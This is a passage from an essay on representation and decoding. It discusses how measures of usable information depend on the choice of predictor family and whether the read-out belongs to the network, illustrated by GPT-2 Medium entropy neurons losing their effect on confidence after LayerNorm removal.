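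The objection is stronger when the read-out belongs only to the analyst. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that each have one bit of usable information about a binary outcome, relative to the same family of predictors. One always classifies the outcome correctly, while the other is wrong half the time, no better than if it ignored its input. The measure correctly describes what a good predictor could get from each system's input, but it misses this difference between the systems. Researchers can also choose a family that gives the answer they want, which is a reason to justify the choice before seeing the results.

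A claim of encoding is not subjective when the read-out, like the activity it reads, is part of the network. In a brain, though, such a claim may be impossible to check, as the referee who reviewed Orhan and Ma's work pointed out. Leaving the read-out unstated would also hide changes in what a network does. For example, after researchers removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium, the entropy neurons' output weights looked much the same, but the neurons had lost their effect on the model's confidence.
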